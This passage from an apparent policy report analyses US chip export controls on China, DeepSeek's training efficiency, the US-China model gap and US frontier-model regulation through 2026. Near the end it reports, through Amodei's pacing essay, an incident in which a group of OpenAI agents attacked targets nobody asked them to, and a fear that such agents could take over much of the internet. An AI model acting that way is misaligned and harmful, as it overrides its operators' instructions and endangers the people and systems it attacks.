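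*Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from FDD, a think tank that favours the controls, replies that China was already promoting domestic chips before any US restrictions, through its 2014 chip fund, the Made in China 2025 industrial strategy and successive five-year plans. FDD thinks the controls make these plans harder to carry out, because China still can't reliably produce some of the machines, memory and design software it needs.

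The list of earlier plans is good evidence that the controls didn't start the drive, and CSIS agrees that the drive is much older. But CSIS claims that the controls made it more urgent, and the list can't refute that.

### Money, mandates and output

The three national chip funds are the easiest part of the spending to compare.

| Fund | Capital | Share of China's GDP that year |
|---|---|---|
| First (2014) | 139 billion yuan | 0.22% |
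| Second (2019) | 204 billion yuan | 0.21% |
| Third (2024) | 344 billion yuan | 0.26% |

The third fund was two and a half times as large as the first, but the Chinese economy had doubled by then. If the third fund had been the same share of GDP as the first two, it would have been about 285 billion yuan. It was about 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) larger than that. This difference is a rough upper limit on what the 2022 controls added to the fund, because the AI boom could also have made it larger.

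CSIS estimates that China has put about $150 billion of public money into chips since 2014, including spending outside the national funds. There is no reliable breakdown by year, so local governments or state banks may have increased their support more sharply than the central government did.

Purchasing rules changed more clearly, from targets to much more direct instructions. According to DIGITIMES's *China's Big Fund*, China wanted to supply 40% of its own chips by 2020 and 70% by 2025. It reached only about 30% in 2025. In 2024 the industry ministry reportedly ordered telecoms operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027.

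Companies also began to act without being ordered to. By May 2021 the memory-chip maker YMTC had spent two years removing American products from its supply chain, and had more than 800 staff working on this full-time. YMTC started around the time of the action against Huawei, well before the 2022 controls.

The strongest evidence for CSIS's view comes from chipmaking machines. Chinese makers of these machines had only 10–15% of their home market before the controls tightened, despite years of subsidies. Their share rose to 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025, above the government's target of 30%.

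A ban can raise Chinese toolmakers' share of the Chinese market without any extra Chinese production. Suppose Chinese factories buy 100 machines a year, 12 of them Chinese. If a ban blocks half of the foreign machines and Chinese toolmakers sell no more than before, the Chinese share rises to 21%. But many American toolmakers are still selling more to China each year because its chip industry is growing so quickly, so blocked foreign sales can't explain most of the rise. Chinese toolmakers have sold many more machines, probably mostly for making older types of chips.

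Chip output is less informative, partly because the figures count a washing-machine controller and an AI processor equally. Output fell by 9.8% in 2022, which CSIS links to the controls. But the controls began only in October, and China spent part of that year under Covid lockdowns while demand for electronics slumped worldwide. Official figures show output growing 20% a year from 2014 to 2021, from about 100 billion chips to 360 billion, and then 8% a year to reach 450 billion in 2024. From the 2022 low to 2024, it grew 18% a year.

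### What to compare China with

A fair counterfactual is a China with the same pre-2018 plans and the same AI boom, but no limits on the chips and chipmaking machines it could buy. Comparing China in 2026 with China in 2021 would attribute the effects of the boom to the controls.

CXMT, China's leading maker of memory chips, earned seven times as much revenue in the third quarter of 2026 as it had a year earlier. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, presents this growth as evidence that the controls have accelerated a drive for self-sufficiency. But CXMT's chief executive attributed it to new factory capacity and to high prices during a shortage of memory chips.

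Other governments also put large sums into chipmaking, although nobody had cut off their supply of chips. In 2022 the United States authorised $52.7 billion for its own chip industry, and the EU and Japan started large programmes at about the same time. They were reacting to pandemic shortages and their dependence on Taiwan, both of which would also have worried China.

CSIS says the switch to Chinese chips is most visible in older types, which US controls mostly leave alone. If the controls were the main cause, Chinese companies should have switched fastest where foreign products became unavailable. CSIS explains the switch in older chips partly as insurance against future controls, but also mentions government pressure and the improving quality of Chinese chips, which needed no American action.

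Made in China 2025 also covered industries that did not face a similar cut-off. China became a world leader in electric cars while its carmakers could still buy foreign parts. It has also subsidised airliners for years, but its main model still uses foreign engines. Chinese subsidies sometimes succeed without outside pressure, so the controls may not be what turned a failing chip policy into a more successful one.

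The controls, including the early action against Huawei, probably led Chinese chipmakers to buy domestic machines several years earlier than they otherwise would have. There is much less evidence that the controls greatly increased central government spending.

### Importance and reliability

Chinese officials could have learned from the controls that AI is important, which would be a signal effect. Officials who already thought so could also have learned that the United States is an unreliable supplier, a *supply-risk effect*.

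US actions against ZTE and Huawei are the clearest examples of supply risk. The United States was punishing the two companies over sanctions and did not claim that AI chips were decisive, but China still made chip self-sufficiency a higher priority.

The 2022 controls could have carried both messages, because they were openly about AI. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes them as about AI, not primarily chips. But China had already had a national AI plan for five years, and it approved a national network of data centres in February 2022, eight months before the controls. ChatGPT appeared less than eight weeks after the controls and would have drawn officials' attention to AI anyway.

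The two effects should also lead to different kinds of spending. Officials who had just discovered AI would fund researchers, universities and software as well as chips, while officials who feared being cut off would concentrate on whatever the United States can withhold. According to American Affairs, Beijing's top industrial priority is to replace foreign chipmaking machines, which suggests supply risk matters more.

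The November rule was an unusually good opportunity to send a signal, because BIS (2026), the Commerce Department agency that issued it, announced that it would protect "American Super Intelligence Technology". Shares in Chinese AI chip suppliers rose sharply in late November, but Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* attributes this to investors expecting Chinese developers to buy more Chinese chips. Those investors were predicting which suppliers would get the orders. *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (Chi, 2026) reports that the Chinese government had already made chips the first priority in its plan for the electronics industry in September.

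The loosening in January 2026 partly tested Huang's argument. The Chinese government encouraged companies to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary" and was reportedly planning to cap imports, according to CSIS. If China were building its own chips only because it could not buy American ones, the government should have welcomed the H200. FDD had predicted in 2025 that China would treat any relaxation as temporary and would not let itself become dependent on American chips.

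This result may have come about because China wanted independence all along, as FDD believes, or because the earlier controls destroyed its trust in American suppliers. If the controls did destroy that trust, lifting them would not undo the effect. The United States tightened the rules again ten months later, so any Chinese official who distrusted the January offer had good reason to.

Chinese companies evidently wanted American chips more than their government did. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that enough restricted Nvidia chips to use more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. This supports Huang's view that Chinese developers prefer Nvidia, but the United States would gain little leverage from that preference if the Chinese government overrode it.

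### What the money bought

Engineers label generations of chip manufacturing in nanometres, and smaller numbers mean more advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC was mass-producing 7-nanometre chips by 2018. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, was selling simple 7-nanometre chips by July 2022, and possibly a year earlier.

In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a more complex 7-nanometre chip from SMIC, and Chinese state media presented it as proof that American sanctions had failed. But the 2023 CSIS paper reports that SMIC had been developing the manufacturing process since at least early 2020. The phone was therefore mostly not a response to the controls of October 2022, though it may have been a response to the restrictions on Huawei. SMIC also depended on foreign machines. Industry experts told CSIS that Chinese toolmakers together could supply less than 10% of the types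 of advanced machine a 7-nanometre factory needs.

Since then, China has found it hard to move beyond 7 nanometres. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* attributes this to the controls on chipmaking machines. Even if Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and four million in 2027, it would produce only 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and 2% in 2027. The percentage would fall because Nvidia's output is growing faster. ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* includes a forecast that no Chinese chip will match Nvidia's 2022 H100 until the end of 2027.

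Huawei's recent output also makes Chinese factories look more capable than they are. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* found that Taiwan's TSMC had made more than 2.9 million of the dies (the pieces of silicon inside the chips) for Huawei's AI processors, in violation of the controls. Huawei relied on this supply through 2024 and 2025.

Some newer evidence is more favourable to China. In September 2026 Huawei said that its next AI processor would be ready in early 2027, nine months ahead of schedule (Ma 2026, *China's chip push gains momentum*). CSIS reports that a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a machine for extreme ultraviolet lithography, which is used to print the most advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells such machines, and the Shenzhen team reportedly used parts from old ones. A working prototype is still far from a factory that can make millions of chips cheaply.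 Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, still rate semiconductors as dominated by the G7 countries and their partners.

For now, the controls hurt Chinese AI developers more than China's new chip industry helps them. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that compute costs Chinese companies about 60% more than it would without sanctions. It also cites reports that they spent about a quarter as much as American companies on AI chips in 2025. If both figures are right, American companies added about 6.4 times as much compute as Chinese companies that year, mostly because Chinese companies spent less.

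The controls may explain more than the 60%, since some Chinese companies would spend more if they could buy better chips. But Chinese companies are also short of money. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* notes that Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. These spending figures don't measure what Chinese developers, most famously DeepSeek, have achieved with less compute.

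The controls may have slightly sped up American AI. When chips are in short supply, each one that Nvidia can't sell to China is available to another customer. The January rule reflected this by requiring sellers to show that exports would not delay American orders.

### Two scenarios for 2030

By late 2026 the United States had between six and nine times as much AI compute as China. Freedom Frequency's *America and China* puts the ratio at about seven, and Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) puts it at nine. New chips could change this ratio quickly. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much new compute as China in 2026 if no American chips reached China, but less than four times as much if Nvidia could sell China its B30A, a more powerful chip than the H200.

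Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, projects how the gap might develop between the total AI compute installed in the United States and the total available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. In the first scenario, President Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent American compute, but only through large American cloud companies. In the second, the United States strictly limits renting, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. Each scenario has one version in which China struggles to expand its own chip production and one in which it succeeds.

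| US compute compared with China's | 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese production | 2030, strong Chinese production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal on rented compute | 7× | 5× | 3× |
| Strict enforcement | 12× | 17× | 5× |

We can use these ratios to test Huang's argument. With strict enforcement and weak domestic chip production, China's compute in 2030 would be about 6% of the American total. Either a deal on American chips or strong domestic production alone would raise it to 20%, and both together to 33%. So access to American chips and success in making its own would each add roughly 13 or 14 percentage points to China's ratio.

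Rhodium Group treats Chinese production as a separate uncertainty, while Huang thinks it depends on American policy. If Huang is completely right, strict enforcement would cause strong Chinese production and a deal would keep it weak, so the gap in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy. Strict enforcement would still give the United States a larger lead in 2027, but China would enter the 2030s with a bigger chip industry and less need for American suppliers. If enforcement caused only part of the difference in production, it would also give the United States a larger lead in 2030 than a deal would.

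Rhodium Group doubts that the United States will fully commit to either policy. It expects fear of Chinese retaliation and changing influence in the White House to keep the rules inconsistent while China continues to build its own industry. Inconsistent rules could create much of the same supply risk as strict controls while limiting China's compute less.

Which policy slows Chinese AI more also depends on when compute matters most. Anthropic and many supporters of the controls think AI may be only months away from designing its successors without human help. If they are right, a 12-fold lead in 2027 could matter far more than how the gap changes by 2030. Huang expects AI to keep developing in the normal way, in which case the size of China's chip industry in the 2030s would matter more.

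## US chip controls and the efficiency of Chinese models

People who argue that a shortage of chips makes AI researchers more inventive usually cite the Chinese company DeepSeek. In December 2024 it published V3, a language model about as good as leading American ones, and put the cost of training it at $5.6 million. A month later it released R1, which reasons through a problem before answering. Nvidia lost more than $600 billion of its market value in one day as investors wondered whether AI still needed so many chips.

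If the controls redirected Chinese research, it should have produced efficient methods that researchers would otherwise have neglected and that suit the chips they could still buy. A few of DeepSeek's choices fit this description, but most would have been just as useful to US labs.

DeepSeek belongs to High-Flyer, a hedge fund that uses AI to trade. By mid-2022 High-Flyer already had more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. DeepSeek trained V3 on a newer chip, the H800, which Nvidia made for China after the controls of October 2022. Those controls applied to chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of their links to other chips. To make the H800, Nvidia slowed the links of its H100 but kept the processing power that AI training needs. Chinese companies could buy the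 H800 legally until October 2023. V3 is therefore evidence about the effects of a fairly mild restriction.

### Using a small part of the model

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an ordinary "dense" model, every token passes through all of the model's parameters. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them.

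When a token reaches such a layer, a router scores each of 256 experts on how well it suits the token. The eight highest-scoring experts process the token, together with one expert that processes every token, and the layer adds up their results. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion (5.5%) for each token.

The router can cause a bottleneck if it keeps choosing the same experts, because the chips that hold the other experts then sit idle. DeepSeek addressed this by slightly lowering an expert's score when that expert was overloaded and raising it when the expert was underused.

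Training DeepSeek's V3 took about 250 billion floating-point operations (FLOP) per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1, a dense model with 405 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, for a total of about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Training Llama 3.1 on the same text would have taken almost ten times as much compute.

None of this depends on export controls. Google researchers were building mixtures of experts by 2017, and the French company Mistral, whose chip purchases were not restricted, released a mixture-of-experts model a year before V3. DeepSeek's version uses more, smaller experts, which helps on any hardware.

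### Working around slow links

V3's experts don't fit on one chip, so DeepSeek spread them over 64 chips in eight machines. A token may have to travel to several machines to reach its eight experts. Chips in the same machine exchange data at about 160 gigabytes a second, while a link between machines carries at most 50. DeepSeek therefore limited each token to experts on at most four machines. Each token crosses the slow link once per machine, and the faster links inside then carry it to the right chips. The four-machine limit halves the worst-case traffic between machines.

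DeepSeek also reduced the time its chips spent waiting for data. Sending data between chips took about as long as the calculations, so with a simple schedule the chips would have been idle half the time. DeepSeek's scheduling algorithm, DualPipe, has each chip calculate for one batch of text while the data for another is in transit. If the two overlap completely, work that would have taken 200 hours takes 100.

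Both methods look like responses to the controls, but sending each token to a machine once and forwarding it inside would have been at least as useful with H100s. For the H800, Nvidia slowed the links inside each machine from 900 gigabytes a second to 400 (counting both directions) but did not slow the links between machines. The links inside were therefore about four times as fast as those between machines, and with H100s they would have been about nine times as fast. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), the company's own account of how it fitted the model to its hardware, nonetheless presents the four-machine rule as a response to the H800's links.

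DeepSeek's decision to avoid tensor parallelism in training is less famous but more clearly a response to the controls. Developers often use this technique to split a single calculation between several chips, but it needs very fast links inside the machine, and the H800's links were too slow. Zhao and colleagues also say that DeepSeek gave each machine eight fast network cards to make up for the slow links.

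### Rewarding correct answers

DeepSeek made R1 by giving V3 further training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the method, called group relative policy optimisation. The model writes 16 answers to each question, and a program scores them for correctness and format. The method then compares each score with those of the rest of the group:

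advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four of the 16 answers are correct and score 1, while the others score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The group average replaces the second large model that the usual alternative needs to estimate how well the first should do.

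R1-Zero, an early version of R1 that learned to reason without any human examples, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on problems from an American mathematics competition. Its training method saves memory and computation on any chip. OpenAI had released a reasoning model, o1, before R1 appeared.

| DeepSeek's method | What it saves | Did it answer a limit of the H800? |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Calculation | No |
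| Experts from at most four machines | Traffic between machines | Mostly no |
| Calculating while data is in transit | Idle time | Partly |
| No tensor parallelism in training | Traffic inside a machine | Yes |
| 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit | Memory and calculation | No |
| Compressed memory of earlier text | Memory when the model is in use | No |
| Scoring answers against a group | A second large model | No |

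The 8-bit numbers did require a workaround because Nvidia's chips rounded running totals too roughly. But this weakness came from the design of the whole chip generation, including the H100, not from American rules.

### What $5.6 million paid for

The published cost is the 2.788 million chip-hours used for V3's final training, multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The main training run used about 96% of those hours. The rest were used to train the model to handle longer texts and respond usefully to users.

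DeepSeek stated that the figure left out earlier research and test runs, which were substantial. For example, to check that 8-bit numbers were accurate enough, the company trained a model the size of V2, V3's predecessor, on about a trillion tokens. At V2's 155 billion operations per token, that test took about 4% as much compute as V3's final run. The figure also leaves out salaries, R1's additional training and the cost of buying chips. CSIS cites an estimate by the consulting firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had spent $1.63 billion on servers, almost 300 times the published cost. The two figures measure different things, but the larger one is a better guide to what a competitor would need.

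DeepSeek's engineers also reported that the controls limited them. They designed a network that could connect 16,384 chips, but connected only about 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints". V3's main training run took almost eight weeks. With eight times as many chips, it could in principle have taken one week, leaving seven for other experiments.

### Does scarcity make researchers inventive?

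Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published nine days after R1, argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese AI. A company with plenty of chips has little reason to use them efficiently, but DeepSeek's engineers knew they could not succeed just by adding more hardware. "Scarcity fosters innovation," it concluded. Once China makes its own advanced chips, it will have both the hardware and the efficient methods.

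A week later, *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), from the American research organisation RAND, replied that every leading developer looks for efficiency. US companies were also producing smaller, cheaper models, and the compute needed for a given result had been halving about every eight months for twelve years. CSIS likewise thinks DeepSeek continued this trend without greatly accelerating it. High-Flyer had been obsessed with efficient computing before the controls because trading firms compete to react fastest.

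RAND's other main objection is that scarcity reduces the number of experiments. Researchers try many methods that fail, and a company with more chips can try more methods. RAND argues that if a lack of compute drove invention, poorly equipped start-ups would lead the field. The comparison with start-ups isn't very convincing, because they also lack money and staff, and Brookings could reply that some pressure helps while too much does harm.

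The argument about experiments is stronger, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, seems to agree. In July 2024 he said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He has also said that Chinese companies need two to four times as much compute for the same results. CSIS attributes this to their use of H800s, but DeepSeek's engineers report running nearly all communication between chips at the same time as computation, so V3 probably needed less extra compute than that.

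CSIS accepts that Chinese companies chose efficiency methods that suited the H800. The controls therefore redirected some engineering work. It is much harder to establish whether they also led to more invention overall. Unlike DeepSeek, the leading American companies mostly don't publish their methods and compute, so outsiders can't check whether V3 was more efficient than its closed rivals. According to CSIS, US companies had already discovered some of DeepSeek's methods and kept them secret.

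RAND also points out that tighter controls had not yet taken full effect. Without H800s, DeepSeek would have had to use the H20, which has less than a sixth of the H100's processing power. Changing the schedule, as DualPipe did to compensate for slow links, cannot compensate for a shortage of processing power.

### How much compute an invention needs

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett (2025) tried to measure how much compute researchers need to improve algorithms. He catalogued 36 innovations that Meta used to train Llama 3 or DeepSeek used to train V3. For each one, he used the original publication to estimate the total number of operations in its experiments and the speed of the hardware.

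Many important ideas took little computation to develop. The experiments behind the Transformer, the basis of today's language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the computation in V3's final run. Nine of the 36 innovations needed hardly any computation, but some of those nine needed a lot of hardware. For example, researchers can test a new way to coordinate hundreds of chips in minutes, but only if they have the chips.

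Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under a cap on compute or a cap on hardware. About half used no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 model, and about half used no more hardware than eight H100s. The two halves differ, so imposing both caps would block more than half of the innovations. He concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls were unlikely to slow it in rival countries, which already had enough chips.

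However, the requirements are growing quickly. Among innovations that needed significant computation, the amount rose 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). Hardware requirements rose 2.1-fold a year. If these trends continue, the typical innovation of 2028 will need about a thousand H100s, and the typical one that needs significant computation will use about 10^24 FLOP. Barnett thinks caps at that level could slow progress, although they would still be 10 to 100 times lower than what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

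#### What the count leaves out

The study counts only published experiments, so it misses the failed attempts and early exploration that RAND expects scarcity to reduce. The real compute behind each innovation was therefore higher, perhaps much higher. But researchers with fewer chips might have run smaller experiments and stopped hopeless ones sooner, so the published amounts aren't a strict minimum.

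It also counts the first publication of an idea and generally not the later work that showed the idea works at scale. A method that helps a small model may not help a large one, so a developer that can't test at scale takes a risk each time it adopts a new method. Barnett lists other gaps, including the secret methods of closed companies and everything after a model's main training, such as the reinforcement learning behind R1.

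Another problem is that each innovation counts equally, however useful it was. DeepSeek's own inventions were among those that took the most compute to develop. Barnett estimates that its version of the mixture of experts took 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP and its method of compressing the memory of earlier text took 1.6 × 10^23, both far above the GPT-2 cap. That cap would have allowed half of all innovations but ruled out the ones that made DeepSeek famous.

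Barnett's catalogue also weakens the scarcity argument in a way he doesn't discuss. DeepSeek developed only five of the 17 innovations he traced in V3, and he warns that even this share is probably too high because companies tend to cite their own work. Most of V3's efficiency came from researchers elsewhere, largely in the United States, whom the controls did not affect.

### Gains that appear only at scale

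An idea can take little compute to invent and still need a lot of compute to be useful. The main evidence is the work of Gundlach and colleagues on the Transformer, described earlier. Their Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the older LSTM to reach an easy level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. They extrapolate that, at 2023 compute levels, the move to early Transformers reduced the compute needed by about 350-fold.

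The usual estimate is that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. For models trained with little compute, Gundlach and colleagues found gains of less than 100-fold, or about 1.5-fold a year at most. They warn that limits on compute could make new methods harder to discover as well as less useful, because a method that helps a lot at large scale may show little benefit in a small test.

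*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates the idea with an extreme case. Let *A* be the quality of a developer's algorithms and *T* its training compute. The usual assumption is that capability equals *A* × *T*, so doubling *A* always doubles capability. If capability instead equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, better algorithms increase it only when *A* is less than *T*. A developer with *A* = 100 and *T* = 10 has a capability of 100, and better algorithms alone won't increase it. If *T* rises to 100, capability rises to 10,000.

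The same paper suggests another reading of the evidence, in which researchers found methods that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. That is why the paper suggests a lasting limit could produce methods for small training runs. Barnett also finds it plausible that strict caps would do this. This is the best remaining case for redirection, but V3 isn't evidence for it, because DeepSeek was still using compute on a large scale.

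Researchers disagree about how much the gains depend on scale. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues found the effect of scale negligible. But they fitted statistical models to published results, in which newer algorithms and larger training runs usually arrive together, so their method may not separate the two well. Gundlach and colleagues tested the algorithms directly, but only in small models. They did not test better data or reinforcement learning, and they accept that the LSTM might do better if it were tuned carefully at every size.

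The two lines of research are more compatible than their conclusions suggest, because Barnett measured the compute needed to invent a method, while Gundlach and colleagues measured the compute needed to benefit from it. A country with few chips can read about the Transformer, or even invent it, but will gain less from it than a country with many.

### Efficient methods help rivals with more chips

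DeepSeek described nearly all of its innovations in detail, and by early 2025 American companies were adapting them. CSIS expects those companies to benefit more than Chinese ones, because they can apply the same methods to many more chips.

The United States currently has roughly seven times as much total AI compute as China. If a method doubles every developer's efficiency, a company with seven times as much compute as its rival still has seven times as much effective compute. If the method works better at scale, the gap widens. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by 63% each time compute grows about fourfold. If a new method behaved the same way, a developer with one seventh of the compute would get about half the benefit.

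American companies share less in return. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) predicts that smaller developers will eventually catch up with the frontier because better hardware and algorithms reach everyone, but that this would take much longer if leading companies kept their advances secret. Chip controls could therefore lead Chinese researchers to invent efficient methods that speed up American AI, while American methods reach China slowly.

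Efficiency also did not reduce the demand for chips. The price of renting H100s on Amazon's cloud service rose after DeepSeek released R1, as customers began to use DeepSeek's models. The largest American data-centre companies announced plans to spend almost 50% more in 2025 than in 2024, though they would probably have increased spending anyway.

Once a method is public, no government can withdraw it. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett classifies continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. The methods in DeepSeek-V3 are as available to someone trying to evade a future limit as to OpenAI.

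### How far behind China is in late 2026

For much of 2026, Chinese models seemed to be catching up. In April, Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. In June, Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6%, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run China Daily, gave a figure of about 3%, which it also called a record low.

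These percentages come from different tests, so they don't form a trend. They can also make a gap look smaller than it is. If one model answers 97% of questions correctly and another 94%, the gap is three percentage points, but the weaker model makes twice as many mistakes.

But by early December, no Chinese model was left in the top ten of an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to the Chinese technology news site Huxiu (*中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？*, 2026). The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47 points, 18 behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In January the gap had been only four points. Part of the increase comes from a new version of the index, which gives more weight to unpublished questions and to complex tasks that a model must do by itself. However, the gap also grew from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by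 seven points and the best Chinese score by one.

The same tests are some evidence against the idea that scarcity has made Chinese developers unusually efficient. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at an average cost of $1.01 per task, while GLM-5.4, from the Chinese company Zhipu, scored 42 at $5.08. Prices also reflect profit margins and the quality of the chips that run the model, so cost per task doesn't directly measure the efficiency of the algorithms. In July, though, Bloomberg Intelligence still described efficiency as the Chinese companies' main strength.

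Epoch AI finds that the most capable model has always been American since 2023, and that Chinese models have reached the same level an average of seven months later, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, raised the possibility of a nine-month lag in late November, which would be longer than average but well within that range.

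scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that even a lag measured in months depends on the method, because companies release models only every few weeks or months. If American models scored 48 in January and 55 in April, and a Chinese model scores 50 in July, the Chinese model is six months behind the January model and three months behind the April one. Drawing a straight line between the two American scores to estimate when American models reached 50 gives a lag of about five months.

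Efficient methods are only one possible explanation for why Chinese models' lag has stayed fairly steady since 2023 despite the chip controls. Chinese companies also had older stockpiles, H800s, smuggled chips and rented data centres abroad. They could also learn from the leaders, which usually takes fewer resources than discovering something first.

### Learning from American models

A developer can learn from a leader through distillation, which means training its own model on the answers of a better one. Companies routinely do this with their own models, as DeepSeek did when it used an R1-type model to improve V3's reasoning. Distilling a competitor's model lets a developer gain some of that model's abilities without paying for the research behind them.

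In January 2025 OpenAI said it had indications that DeepSeek might have distilled its models without permission. CSIS considers the evidence quite strong, because early DeepSeek models often identified themselves as ChatGPT. This shows that their training data contained ChatGPT's answers, but such answers were common online by then, so DeepSeek may not have collected all of them deliberately.

Distillation can't easily explain R1-Zero's progress in mathematics, because R1-Zero was rewarded for correct answers, not for imitating anyone's reasoning. It also can't explain V3's low training cost per token, which came from the model's design and the engineering around it. But distillation might have improved V3, the model underlying R1-Zero, which would partly explain why V3's low cost seemed so impressive.

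How much Chinese progress depends on the outputs of American models remains uncertain. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*, published in November 2026, reports that the US government and American AI companies are cracking down on methods that Chinese developers have "long relied on". If distillation has been essential, Chinese models should soon fall further behind, especially in skills that are hard to check automatically and so hard to teach the way DeepSeek taught R1 mathematics.

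The fall in the December rankings came too early to be good evidence of this, because developers had probably trained most of those models before the crackdown. Later results will also be hard to interpret, because the United States restricted rented compute in the same month. A wider gap in 2027 could come from the loss of American chips, the loss of answers from American models, or faster progress at the American companies.

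## US action on frontier models from 2023 to 2026

The United States has regulated frontier models much more lightly than the chips they run on. Its first general rule came on 30 October 2023, when President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety. Companies that trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP had to tell the government about the training run, how they protected the model from theft and how it performed in safety tests. The order did not limit the size of training runs or let officials block a release.

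Few companies came near the threshold. Training Llama 3.1, Meta's largest model of 2024, took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, less than half the threshold. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025.

Neither the order nor its repeal seems to have changed the pace of AI. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, although recent data are scarce. The order probably did not attract much new money either. ChatGPT had been out for eleven months when the order was issued, and Microsoft had announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023.

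### The models withdrawn in June 2026

In June 2026 the Trump administration issued an order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used its export control powers to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice.

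All three measures restricted access to finished models, and there is no sign that they slowed training. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer. He was arguing for a slowdown, so he had some reason to stress the speed. But METR's outside assessment also found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier.

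The lost revenue can't have slowed training much either, because the withdrawal lasted only 19 days. Losing all its sales for that long would have cost Anthropic about 5% of a year's revenue. Cutting its compute by the same proportion would have delayed its progress by about eight days, at the illustrative growth rates used earlier (4-fold a year for compute and 3-fold for efficiency). The actual lost revenue must have been smaller, because Anthropic could still sell its older models.

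The withdrawal could even have helped research briefly, since chips that had served the two models could run experiments. But many customers probably switched to Anthropic's older models, which would have kept most of those chips busy.

A 30-day government review would also have a limited effect. A company that planned to release models in January, May and September would release them in February, June and October. Customers would get each model a month late, but the delay would grow from one model to the next only if the company also had to wait before using each model in its own research.

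It is harder to tell whether Chinese developers gained users from the withdrawal. The timing favoured them, because in June their best models were unusually close to American ones, but anyone who lost access to Anthropic's two best models could also switch to one from OpenAI or Google. *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $81 billion by the end of October. The company evidently did not lose many customers for long, though in such a fast-growing market its rivals could also have gained users.

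Foreign customers may have learned a more lasting lesson, that the US government can remove an American model at short notice. Chip controls gave Chinese buyers the same worry about supply. A company with this worry might keep a copy of an openly available Chinese model, which nobody can withdraw once the company has downloaded it. Companies could be slow to take this precaution, so it would not necessarily appear in usage figures for June.

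### Amodei's case for pacing

On 12 September, Amodei published his first essay on pacing, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He asked AI companies to improve their models more slowly, without halting training, so that safety research could keep up. His first reason was that AI was doing more and more of the work of building the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. His second was the Hugging Face incident described earlier, in which a group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet.

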